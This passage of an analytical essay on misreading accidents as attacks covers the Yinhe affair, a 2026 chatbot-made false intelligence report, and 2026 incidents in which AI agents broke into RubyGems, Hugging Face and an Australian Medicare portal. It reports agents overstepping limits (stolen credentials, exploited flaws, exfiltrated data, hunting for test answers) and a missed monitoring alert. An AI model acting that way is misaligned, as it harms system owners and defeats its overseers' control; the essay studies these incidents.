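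The 2022 panel tried to narrow the definition to cases with a sudden sound or pressure in the ears or head, almost simultaneous symptoms such as loss of balance, a strong sense that the sound or pressure came from a particular direction, and no other known explanation. This definition is more useful than the general label, but if researchers select people because they describe what a beam might feel like, the finding that a beam would explain their symptoms is partly a result of the selection. Whether a case has no other known explanation also depends on how hard doctors have looked for one.

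A better test would fix the definition before anyone knew the results. Doctors would take blood within hours and give the same examinations to nearby colleagues who felt nothing, and sensors at homes and embassies would record radio waves. A strong pulse recorded at the moment several people fell ill would be powerful evidence of an attack. If working sensors repeatedly recorded nothing during typical episodes, a microwave weapon would become much less likely. Such a test would do little for the people who fell ill in Havana in 2016, because nobody took those measurements then.

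## Two Chinese cargo ships: the Yinhe in 1993 and a chatbot's error in 2026

A claim about a ship's cargo is easier to test than one about an invisible beam, because inspectors can open the containers. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors found none. In spring 2026, during a war with Iran, American forces prepared to board another Chinese ship after an analyst wrongly claimed in an intelligence report, produced with the help of an AI chatbot, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

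### The Yinhe, 1993

On 23 July 1993 American diplomats told the Chinese government that the Yinhe, a container ship owned by a state shipping company, had left the port of Dalian for Iran with thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride on board. Weapons makers can use both chemicals to make poison gas, but factories also use them to make products such as dyes and pesticides. China denied that the ship was carrying either chemical. It said the ship's route began in Tianjin and included neither Dalian nor any Iranian port, and that its goods for Iran were due to change ships in Dubai.

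American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, and under American pressure, Gulf states would not let it dock. It waited in international waters for about three weeks. In late August it entered the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi and Chinese officials searched it with American experts as advisers. They opened the containers bound for Iran first and then, at American insistence, the rest of the cargo. On 4 September representatives of all three countries stated in a signed report that neither chemical was on board.

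China demanded an apology and compensation. The United States refused both, and its officials said they had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, which may well be true. They had reason to think such a shipment fairly likely, since the United States imposed sanctions that August over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. In 1997 it also punished Chinese companies for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. The search could not show whether somebody had planned the shipment and then cancelled it or sent it on another ship.

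But good faith answers only the charge of lying. China was also complaining about the weeks of delay and the public accusation, which happened regardless of what the Americans had believed. The United States has never published the intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the "several sources" were independent or all repeated a single report, as happened with the Illinois pump.

The affair damaged American credibility in China. For years afterwards, Chinese officials brought up the Yinhe when American diplomats presented intelligence about weapons sales. Some of those later warnings were accurate, but officials who remembered the Yinhe had an easy reason to dismiss them. According to a popular Chinese story, the Americans also cut off the ship's GPS signal, which persuaded China to build its own satellite navigation system. The United States has not confirmed the story. GPS satellites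 broadcast to every receiver in view, so the Americans would have had to jam the signal locally or degrade it for other ships too.

### What CNN reported in 2026

On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which reported that an alarming document had circulated across the US military that spring. According to the document, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

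Other outlets' summaries of CNN's story describe how the document came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces, had some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot's answer combined publicly available information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to help write up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and circulated it.

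Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered that it had come from a chatbot, and called the operation off. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage, which the other summaries do not mention.

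All of this rests on people whom CNN did not name. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* lists how many of them supported each claim:

| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | 2 |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | 2 |
| The report was "entirely false" | 1 |
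| Similar AI errors have happened elsewhere in the intelligence community | 1 |

A dozen outlets carried the story within days, but they were repeating CNN, so they add no evidence for it. They also disagree on how many people gave the most dramatic quotations. Israel National News attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one source, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two.

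Four people agreeing on the outline of a secret operation is fairly good evidence that something like it happened, but weaker evidence about the details. CNN's sources may have heard the story from one another, and officials who dislike the military's rush to adopt AI would have a reason to play up the danger.

### The cargo, the chatbot and the missing reviewer

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The summaries also don't specify whose weapons programme the parts were supposedly for, although Iran is the obvious guess given the ongoing war.

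Descriptions of the alleged cargo became more serious as the story spread. CNN wrote of "components", as did The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* described "nuclear weapons materials", and the headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* has "nuclear arms on board". A component could be a pump or a special steel tube with many ordinary uses, which a person or a chatbot might easily misjudge from one line of a manifest. Nuclear material would normally mean uranium or plutonium, and shipping a finished bomb would have been a far more serious act of proliferation than shipping either materials or components.

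It is also unclear who combined the intelligence. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined the open and secret sources, while The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave it a mixture of both. In the second version, a person chose the evidence and may have chosen badly before the chatbot produced anything.

CNN did not learn whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. If the chatbot drew on signals intelligence held in government databases, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes, it was probably a government system or had special access to one. An analyst who pasted secret intercepts into a public chatbot would have committed a serious security breach as well as an analytical error. A former senior official told CNN that the distinction matters less than it seems, because the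 internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million personnel used the military's own platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, but nobody has shown that the analyst was one of them.

The most important unknown is how the report was checked. TechRadar notes that there is no information on what verification it went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or on whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had introduced an error. CNN's sources also did not explain why officials looked again when they did. If officials routinely review the underlying intelligence before any boarding, the system worked, although uncomfortably late, but if they caught the error only because one officer happened to be curious, the next false report may get through.

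The Maritime Executive's prediction of a significant diplomatic incident is therefore easier to defend than the claim that the error "almost started a war." An armed boarding of a Chinese ship would have been much more provocative than following the Yinhe, and it would have taken place during a war. But it would have led to war between the two countries only if Chinese leaders had chosen to respond with force and American leaders had then escalated.

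### How the two governments responded

The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN's requests for comment. The military often refuses to discuss intelligence, so their silence is neither a denial nor a confirmation.

The Chinese response also differed from that of 1993, when the Foreign Ministry publicly demanded an apology. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Communist Party-controlled *Global Times*, quoted two Chinese experts but no official. Shen Yi of Fudan University said the two countries needed ways to stop technological failures from turning into security crises, and could set them up without sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said analysts must keep checking information against several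 sources. Neither compared the incident with the Yinhe in the quoted remarks.

A week after CNN's story, the United States announced that the two countries would hold talks on AI and set up an incident channel. Some commentators have linked the talks to the ship, but neither government has.

### Why a standard report is persuasive

The chatbot's claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear parts arrived in a document that was, in The Maritime Executive's words, "formatted like any other". Ynet points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. If the analyst had told a commander in person that the claim came from a chatbot, the commander would probably have asked to see the manifest.

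They have had good reason to. The directive on analytic standards that defines American agencies' probability terms also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. An analyst who tries to do this for a weak claim will often notice the weakness, and a supervisor may notice if the analyst doesn't. A properly formatted report has therefore been a sign that somebody did this work, even to a reader who could not see the evidence.

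AI can produce a properly formatted report with little work. In an invented example, nine in ten sound claims end up in such a report, but only one in ten unsound claims do, because writing one takes effort. The format then has a likelihood ratio of 9, so seeing it should raise a commander's belief in the claim from 10% to 50%. If a chatbot can write up almost anything in a few minutes, perhaps six in ten unsound claims will also end up in formatted reports. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the belief should rise only to 14%. A commander who has not noticed the change will still put the claim at 50%, because the reports look the same.

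Official documents gave weak claims authority long before AI. An Illinois intelligence centre turned a log entry into a report with "Cyber Intrusion" in its title, and in 1964 the NSA issued a translation about an earlier battle as if it described that night's events. But someone had to write those documents, and others had a chance to object during the writing.

The Pentagon is trying to increase the supply of such reports. Its January 2026 AI strategy promises advanced models to about three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and that there is no single standard for verifying their output. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* also relays complaints that the technology puts analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster and that younger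 analysts are more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. These complaints also come from unnamed officials, and CNN's story as retold there includes no figures comparing the error rates of AI-assisted and ordinary reports. Without such figures, one bad report cannot show that AI has made American intelligence less accurate overall.

Labelling AI-assisted reports would help for a while, but once most reports carry the label, commanders will no longer be able to use it to decide which ones to doubt. Attaching the original evidence to each important claim would be more useful. A commander who could click from "nuclear components" to the line in the manifest could see in a minute how much the chatbot had added.

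### Two checks, at different points

| | Yinhe, 1993 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged cargo | Two ingredients for chemical weapons | Components of a nuclear weapons programme |
| Origin of the claim | Intelligence that remains secret | A chatbot's answer about a manifest |
| Form it took | A formal accusation to China | A standard intelligence report |
| Check that exposed the error | Inspectors searched the cargo | Officials re-examined the report |
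| Timing of the check | Six weeks after the accusation | Shortly before the planned boarding |

The inspection at Dammam was the stronger test because it left no doubt about what was on the Yinhe, and three governments signed the result. CNN's source calls the 2026 report "entirely false", but outsiders can't tell whether officials had established what was in the containers or had only found that the evidence did not support the claim. The second finding is enough reason to cancel a boarding, but it doesn't show that the ship had no contraband.

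An advantage of re-examining the evidence is that a government can do it before anyone outside knows about its suspicion. The United States had already accused China when inspectors reached the Yinhe, so even the best possible search could only prove the United States wrong in public. In 2026, officials re-examined the evidence in time, and their government neither made an accusation nor boarded the ship.

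The slow pace in 1993 also helped. The Americans had to find a port and get China's agreement to a search, and despite the anger, those weeks gave both sides time to settle on one without violence. In 2026 the forces were already in the region, and a boarding would have needed only their own commanders' permission. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Writing a report faster does no harm if some of the time saved goes into checking it, but on CNN's account, this report was checked only after the aircraft had taken off.

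## AI agents taken for human attackers in 2026

An AI system wrongly described the cargo in the Chinese ship case, but in three other incidents in 2026, AI systems were the unknown intruders. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on computers and networks by themselves, flooded a software registry in May, entered an Australian government website without permission in June and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which took between nine days and four months to recognise that its own agents were responsible.

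Before anyone connected the May and July intrusions with OpenAI, researchers and victims wrote about an unnamed attacker and did not accuse a foreign government. They wrongly assumed that a person with hostile aims was behind the activity.

### GemStuffer

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers publish and download packages of Ruby code. On 11 and 12 May it received more than 2,000 junk packages. Maciej Mensfeld of its security team announced a "major malicious attack", and RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days.

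The security company Socket gave the name GemStuffer to a campaign that seemed to be part of this flood. Edwards (2026), in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, Socket's report of 13 May, described packages containing meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils: Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth. Most of this material was already public, so it was hard to see why anyone would take it. Edwards suggested that the campaign might be:

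- spam
- a trial version of a worm, a program that spreads by itself
- an automated collector of web pages that misused RubyGems for storage
- a deliberate test of how to abuse a software registry
- a way for the attacker to demonstrate what they could do to government infrastructure

The third suggestion was close to the truth, but Edwards also drew conclusions about the author from two weak clues. He took one coding choice as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", though a language model can also write expert Ruby. He read the use of three access keys as a plan to keep going if RubyGems cancelled one, but several agents working separately, each with its own key, would leave the same traces.

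A second security company, Mend, also wrote about attackers. Its *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* counted tens of thousands of packages from thousands of "attacker-controlled accounts", far more than the 2,000 packages that researchers later traced to OpenAI. Mend sells protection against such attacks and has a reason to make them sound large, but if its count is right, either the researchers found only some of the agents' packages or someone else published some as well.

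### How outsiders identified the agents

The answer came on 11 September from the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit AI safety group. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, followed up a discovery by Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany. They had only the published packages to work from, and relied on three kinds of clue:

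- A program that detects AI-generated text classed the packages they tested as entirely AI-written.
- Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names. Fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai".
- The packages resembled the work of agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two groups had 49 files in common and used the same methods to retrieve documents.

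The first clue is the weakest, because a criminal could also have used a language model. The names suggest OpenAI but are easy to forge. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) found the resemblance to the wiki agents most convincing. That resemblance is also the hardest clue to fake. The packages dated from May and June and the wiki story came out only in September, so someone trying to frame OpenAI would have had to know about the wiki months before the public did.

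The names had been visible since May, but they would have persuaded few people then. Suppose such names are 100 times as likely if OpenAI's agents made the packages as if somebody else did. In May, an analyst who had never heard of a developer's agents attacking a public service might have put the prior probability that OpenAI's agents were responsible at 0.1%, and the names would have raised it only to 9%. By September, after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, a prior of 30% would have been reasonable, and the names would have raised it to 98%.

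OpenAI confirmed the finding and said its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This explains why anyone would go to such lengths for a council calendar, which Edwards had been unable to work out. A person with a web browser would have no reason to, but an agent without ordinary internet access might.

The word "benign" describes the agents' task better than their conduct. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had also tried to steal other users' access keys through a flaw that nobody discovered until July. RubyGems said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw successfully, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The Nightingale Collective identified the agents, although the headline credits RubyGems. The collective's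 researchers understood that OpenAI had never told RubyGems.

Willison thought OpenAI's silence could mean either that it had failed to find the attack in its own records or that it had found the attack and told nobody. The first explanation now looks more likely. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role from the Nightingale Collective. These sources are anonymous, and their account is less damaging to OpenAI than a cover-up would be.

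### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal data and credentials. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. It did not know which AI model powered the agents, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It had reported the incident to law enforcement.

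Hugging Face was right that AI agents were involved but assumed that an "attacker" was using them. It considered whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or chosen a freely available model that had none. In fact, the agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI was testing with some safeguards switched off. Neither of Hugging Face's explanations allowed for a developer's own experiment.

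The assumption was still reasonable in July, because in the GTG-1002 campaign, the best-known precedent, people had chosen the targets and approved the main steps. Hugging Face had noticed that the agents seemed to be running on software made for security research. This was a useful clue, but criminals can use such software too.

When OpenAI's staff read the announcement, they at first thought the company might be a victim. OpenAI says in its August technical report that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Its investigators traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company.

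On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where OpenAI's agents had stored their files. Someone could have planted one of these clues, but OpenAI also had records of what its agents had done. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day.

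*OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) relayed a report about the delay, and OpenAI's own dates roughly agree. The agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI recognised their work nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended. OpenAI might have taken longer if the agents had left its own systems alone, because the 19 July alert was about those systems.

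OpenAI's monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders linked it to the same cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Wiedermann-Möller later found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May, although there is no evidence that they got in then.

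The first public accounts of the intrusion differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI said its agents had got in with stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face said the intruder had begun with a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report includes both accounts, which described different parts of one intrusion. An outsider comparing the companies' statements in July could reasonably have wondered whether there had been two intrusions.

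Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI's account supports this, but the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July, so their review could not establish what OpenAI should have noticed in May and June.

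### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is different because the victim did not notice anything. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

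Documents tabled in parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
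- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he complains that OpenAI did not tell the government about it until 10 September. He was right to object, since the company had known for at least four weeks. But his own office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email, and the government had to ask why its systems had failed to detect the agent.

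Nobody blamed the wrong party for this breach, because the agency learned of it from the company responsible. If Services Australia had detected the agent itself in June, it would have found an unknown intruder in a government health system, without the company's email to explain it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent may also have contacted three other public bodies, two of them health-related. Marles said in September that these contacts appeared normal. But according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent turned to Medicare only after failing to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In June, a failed attempt on one health body followed by a break-in at another could easily have looked like a planned campaign.

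### How long the correct answer took

| Incident | Agents' activity | Correct attribution | Delay | Who worked it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemStuffer | Main flood began 11 May | 11 September | 4 months | Outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August; government told 10 September | Up to 54 days; 83 days for the government | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | Main break-in began 11 July | 20 July; made public 21 July | 9 days | OpenAI and Hugging Face together |

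RubyGems and Hugging Face both noticed a problem and reported it within days, so the victims' speed does not explain why RubyGems waited four months for an answer and Hugging Face less than a week. OpenAI solved the Hugging Face case quickly because an alert led its investigators to the right files and Hugging Face could compare them with its own. Nobody made such a comparison for RubyGems until September.

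If Reuters's sources are right, OpenAI reviewed billions of runs and found one agent's visit to an Australian statistics portal, but missed some 2,000 packages, hundreds of them bearing the company's initials. If RubyGems had asked OpenAI in August whether its agents were responsible, OpenAI might have denied it in good faith, so a denial would have been weak evidence.

### What looked hostile and what did not fit

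The agents showed most of the signs that investigators look for in skilled intruders. They used other people's credentials, found unreported flaws, moved between systems and stored stolen data with outside services. At Hugging Face they did much of this over a weekend, when a human attacker might expect fewer people to be watching. They also shared passwords and techniques on an improvised message board, much as a hacking team would.

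All this was good evidence of skill and persistence but poor evidence of purpose. An agent that needs a file it cannot reach has the same practical problems as a spy and can solve many of them the same way. Until recently, investigators could also assume that anyone capable of such an intrusion had spent years learning how, which ruled out most people without a serious motive, but an agent can have the skill without such a motive.

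The material the agents chose was a better clue to who was responsible. In May they collected publicly available documents. At Hugging Face they were looking for answers to the test they were taking, and they copied data that included private files from a set of cybersecurity exercises. A rival AI company might also have wanted those files, but an ordinary thief probably wouldn't have.

The Hugging Face agents were also careful. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent the cloud system a potentially destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This counts against sabotage but not against espionage, because a spy who wants to stay hidden also avoids breaking things.

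The agents did little to hide who they were. They put OpenAI's initials on their packages, and one agent called its own program a "malicious crawler" in a note in its code. A criminal would have little reason to write that note, and the agent may only have been describing what such a program usually is, but the note looks like a confession when read alone.

### Why no state came under suspicion

Neither Edwards, in May, nor Hugging Face, in July, named a country. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, written before OpenAI came forward, notes that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. It mentions state hackers only as starting to build similar tools. Officials may have had private suspicions. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement, and Forlini could not establish what the FBI knew or when.

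The circumstances also made an accusation against a state less likely. No hostile government had an obvious use for Southwark's committee agendas, and the source of the Hugging Face attack was publicly unknown for only five days, which limited the time for speculation.

The only foreign product in Axios' story was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Hugging Face's staff used to analyse the attack. They used it because American commercial models had refused to help, as their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. If the staff had found GLM-5.2 behind the attack, it would have been very weak evidence that China was responsible, because anyone can download the model.

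## Why people and organisations infer intent

In May 2026, AI agents looking for public documents flooded RubyGems with junk packages. A security analyst took the packages for the work of an experienced programmer with a plan. People were making this kind of mistake long before AI. Psychologists have measured some of the habits behind it, and political scientists have described others in governments, where they are harder to measure.

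### Reading a purpose into an action

People infer what someone thinks from what he does, even when they know he had little choice. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and told them another student had written it in an exam. Some readers learned that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others learned that the instructor had assigned it. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

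| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

An essay arguing an assigned position is poor evidence of its writer's opinions, so the two figures in the bottom row should have been close. Knowing that the position was assigned only halved the gap, from 42 points to 21.

A second experiment, with 97 students, used the opening speech for a college debate instead of an essay. Readers agreed that a debater told to defend Castro had very little choice, but still thought he leaned towards Castro, so inattention alone doesn't explain their judgement. Some readers had just been made to write a speech for an assigned side themselves, but this made no consistent difference.

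Jones and Harris suggested that these readers might be partly justified, because a good speech might show that the speaker already knew the arguments for that side. So in a third experiment they gave the speaker a list of ready-made arguments, and listeners still judged his views by what he said.

This result has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated a 2002 version of the experiment, about the death penalty, with 7,197 people. On a 15-point scale, readers rated the writer's support for the death penalty at 11.0 when the assigned essay was for it and 4.5 when it was against it. The gap was wider among readers who found the essay persuasive, which fits the defence that Jones and Harris suggested. The tendency may be partly cultural. In the 2002 study, the gap was about 7.5 points among American students but about 2 among Japanese students.

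President Reagan inferred from the killing of Flight 007's passengers that the Soviets had meant to kill them. He did not take into account that the Soviets had shot the plane down in the dark and in a hurry.

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, asked more directly whether people prefer to see intention. Participants read sentences such as "She broke the vase" and decided whether people generally do such things on purpose or by accident. Eisenkoeck (2019), in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, reports that participants with 2.4 seconds to answer judged 22% of the usually accidental actions intentional, while those with five seconds judged 15% intentional. Rosset concluded that people assume intention by default and need time to correct themselves.

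This finding is less secure. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow, 2012) found no such effect of time pressure, and its participants answered faster and more consistently when they judged an action unintentional. Eisenkoeck points out that the study had a smaller sample, and that time pressure did make a difference when the researchers combined all the ambiguous sentences. In her own replication with 294 people, the figures were 32% under time pressure and 27% without it.

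Some of this difference probably came from guessing. People in a hurry also made more mistakes in both directions on sentences with an obvious answer, and random guesses pull any low percentage up towards 50. When Eisenkoeck removed participants who had got several obvious sentences wrong, the difference remained, at 28% to 23%. But her other experiments did not support Rosset's explanation for the difference.

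She also describes a test in which people watched a finger move down with a piano-style key and judged whether the person had pressed it or a hidden mechanism had pulled it. The mechanism had pulled it every time, but they answered "intentional" in 64% of trials. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because in ordinary life a finger on a key nearly always moves on purpose.

In both sets of results, even hurried people judged most accident-like actions to be accidents. A bias of five to seven percentage points could change a close decision, but it explains little of why the crew of the Vincennes saw an attacking fighter. The crew were in a gun battle and had warnings of an attack, which probably affected them much more.

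### What leaders already believe

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought such expectations mattered most. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he argues that decision-makers fit new information into the image they already have of another state, especially when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident in the image. He drew partly on laboratory experiments. In one, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colours, such as red spades, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. In another, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did.

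Jervis thought diplomats might resemble the police students. People whose job is to spot aggressors early will rarely miss one, but they will more often wrongly suspect a state that wants to keep the peace.

He also suggested that an image survives more easily when the contrary evidence comes in small pieces, because each piece is easy to dismiss. This could help explain why NSA staff in August 1964 kept believing in the second Tonkin attack despite dozens of reports to the contrary.

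Jervis also hypothesised that leaders see the behaviour of other states as more centralised and coordinated than it is. They know about the muddles in their own government but see only the results of the muddles in a rival's. In 1964, for example, Hanoi treated the commando raids and the destroyer patrol as one operation.

These explanations are hypotheses supported by selected examples that are hard to interpret. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, points out that it is difficult to identify a misperception and to show that it helped cause a war. For example, when Johnson ordered air strikes in 1964, he believed that a second attack had taken place in the Gulf of Tonkin, but he already had a draft resolution and was running for election, so it is hard to tell how much the belief influenced his decision.

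Jervis warned against treating every such error as irrational. It is logical for someone who believes that a rival is aggressive to distrust its moves. Churchill and Chamberlain both fitted each ambiguous German action into what they already believed about Hitler, and Churchill happened to be right. Russian military intelligence sabotaged the Winter Olympics and Moscow denied it, so a Finnish official has good reason to suspect Russia when a cable breaks.

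This is a fair defence of starting with a high prior, but it does not justify counting the same suspicion twice. Suppose a government thinks sabotage likely, blames a rival for ten unexplained breakdowns, and then cites those ten "attacks" as a reason to blame the rival for an eleventh. If the breakdowns were equally likely with or without sabotage, the government has a long list of apparent offences but no new evidence.

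### Why a true account of an accident can sound like an excuse

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. In the Iberian blackout, for example, the last stage of the collapse took less than half a minute.

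Other researchers thought good organisations could prevent such accidents through training, backup equipment and a strong concern for safety. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the weapons' good safety record to make this a hard test for Perrow's view, but he found a long series of close calls.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead, and their pilots believed that war had begun. Someone from the command post drove out and stopped them on the runway.

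If those planes had taken off and one had crashed or fired a weapon, the United States would have had to tell Moscow that a bear and a wiring fault had caused the launch. A Soviet general could reasonably have found this hard to believe.

Comparing the chance of one particular coincidence with the chance of a deliberate act is a mistake, because many other coincidences could also have caused an accident. Suppose a system has 10,000 dangerous combinations of faults, each with a one in ten million chance of occurring on a given day. Some combination will then occur about once every thousand days, or roughly every three years. People who hear the explanation afterwards will hear only about the one in ten million coincidence, although an accident of some kind was to be expected.

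Perrow's theory relies on complexity and coupling, which are hard to measure, so an analyst can easily find plenty of both once something has gone wrong. The theory gives a reason to take accidents seriously as an explanation, but it can't establish that a particular failure was accidental. A saboteur might even choose a complicated system because its failure could pass for an accident.

### How a doubtful report becomes a warning

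Large organisations could not work if everybody passed on everything they knew, so people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). The next reader cannot judge how doubtful the conclusion was.

The Illinois water pump report shows how much uncertainty can be lost in a summary. For the report to be true, a thief had to have stolen the contractor's password, used it to switch the equipment on and off, and burned out the pump by doing so. If each step had a 60% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole story had a chance of about 22%. An analyst could accurately write "probably" at each step, but a busy official who shortens this to "Russian hackers destroyed a pump" drops every "probably" and presents an unlikely story as fact.

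Different offices can also understand the same words differently. Jervis takes an example from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. In November 1941 Washington told General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took the phrase to mean sabotage. Each side assumed the other had the same background information.

Secrecy makes these errors harder to catch, because the person who could correct a claim may never see the evidence for it. In the Gulf of Tonkin, Captain Herrick could not compare the warning from Phu Bai with the intercept behind it. People with only part of the evidence may also trust others too much, as the captain of the Sides did when he kept quiet about Flight 655.

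Officers also have personal reasons to prefer a false alarm to a missed attack. The captain of the Stark, who had not fired at the Iraqi jet that attacked his ship, lost his command, was reprimanded and retired early, whereas the captain of the Vincennes was decorated. The Navy had good reason to punish the failure to defend the Stark. But an officer who correctly holds fire usually gets no credit, because nobody hears about a harmless plane that flew past.

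An officer's interests can differ from the state's. Suppose a missed attack and a false alarm would be equally bad for the country, so that it should act only if the probability of an attack is above 50%. If a missed attack would hurt the officer's career 19 times as much as a false alarm, it is in his own interest to act at any probability above 5%.

Whether officials gain by giving a warning depends on what their superiors want to hear, so the incentives do not always favour alarm. According to one former CIA officer, the job on the Havana syndrome inquiry was to calm things down.

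### Ambiguity does not always lead to escalation

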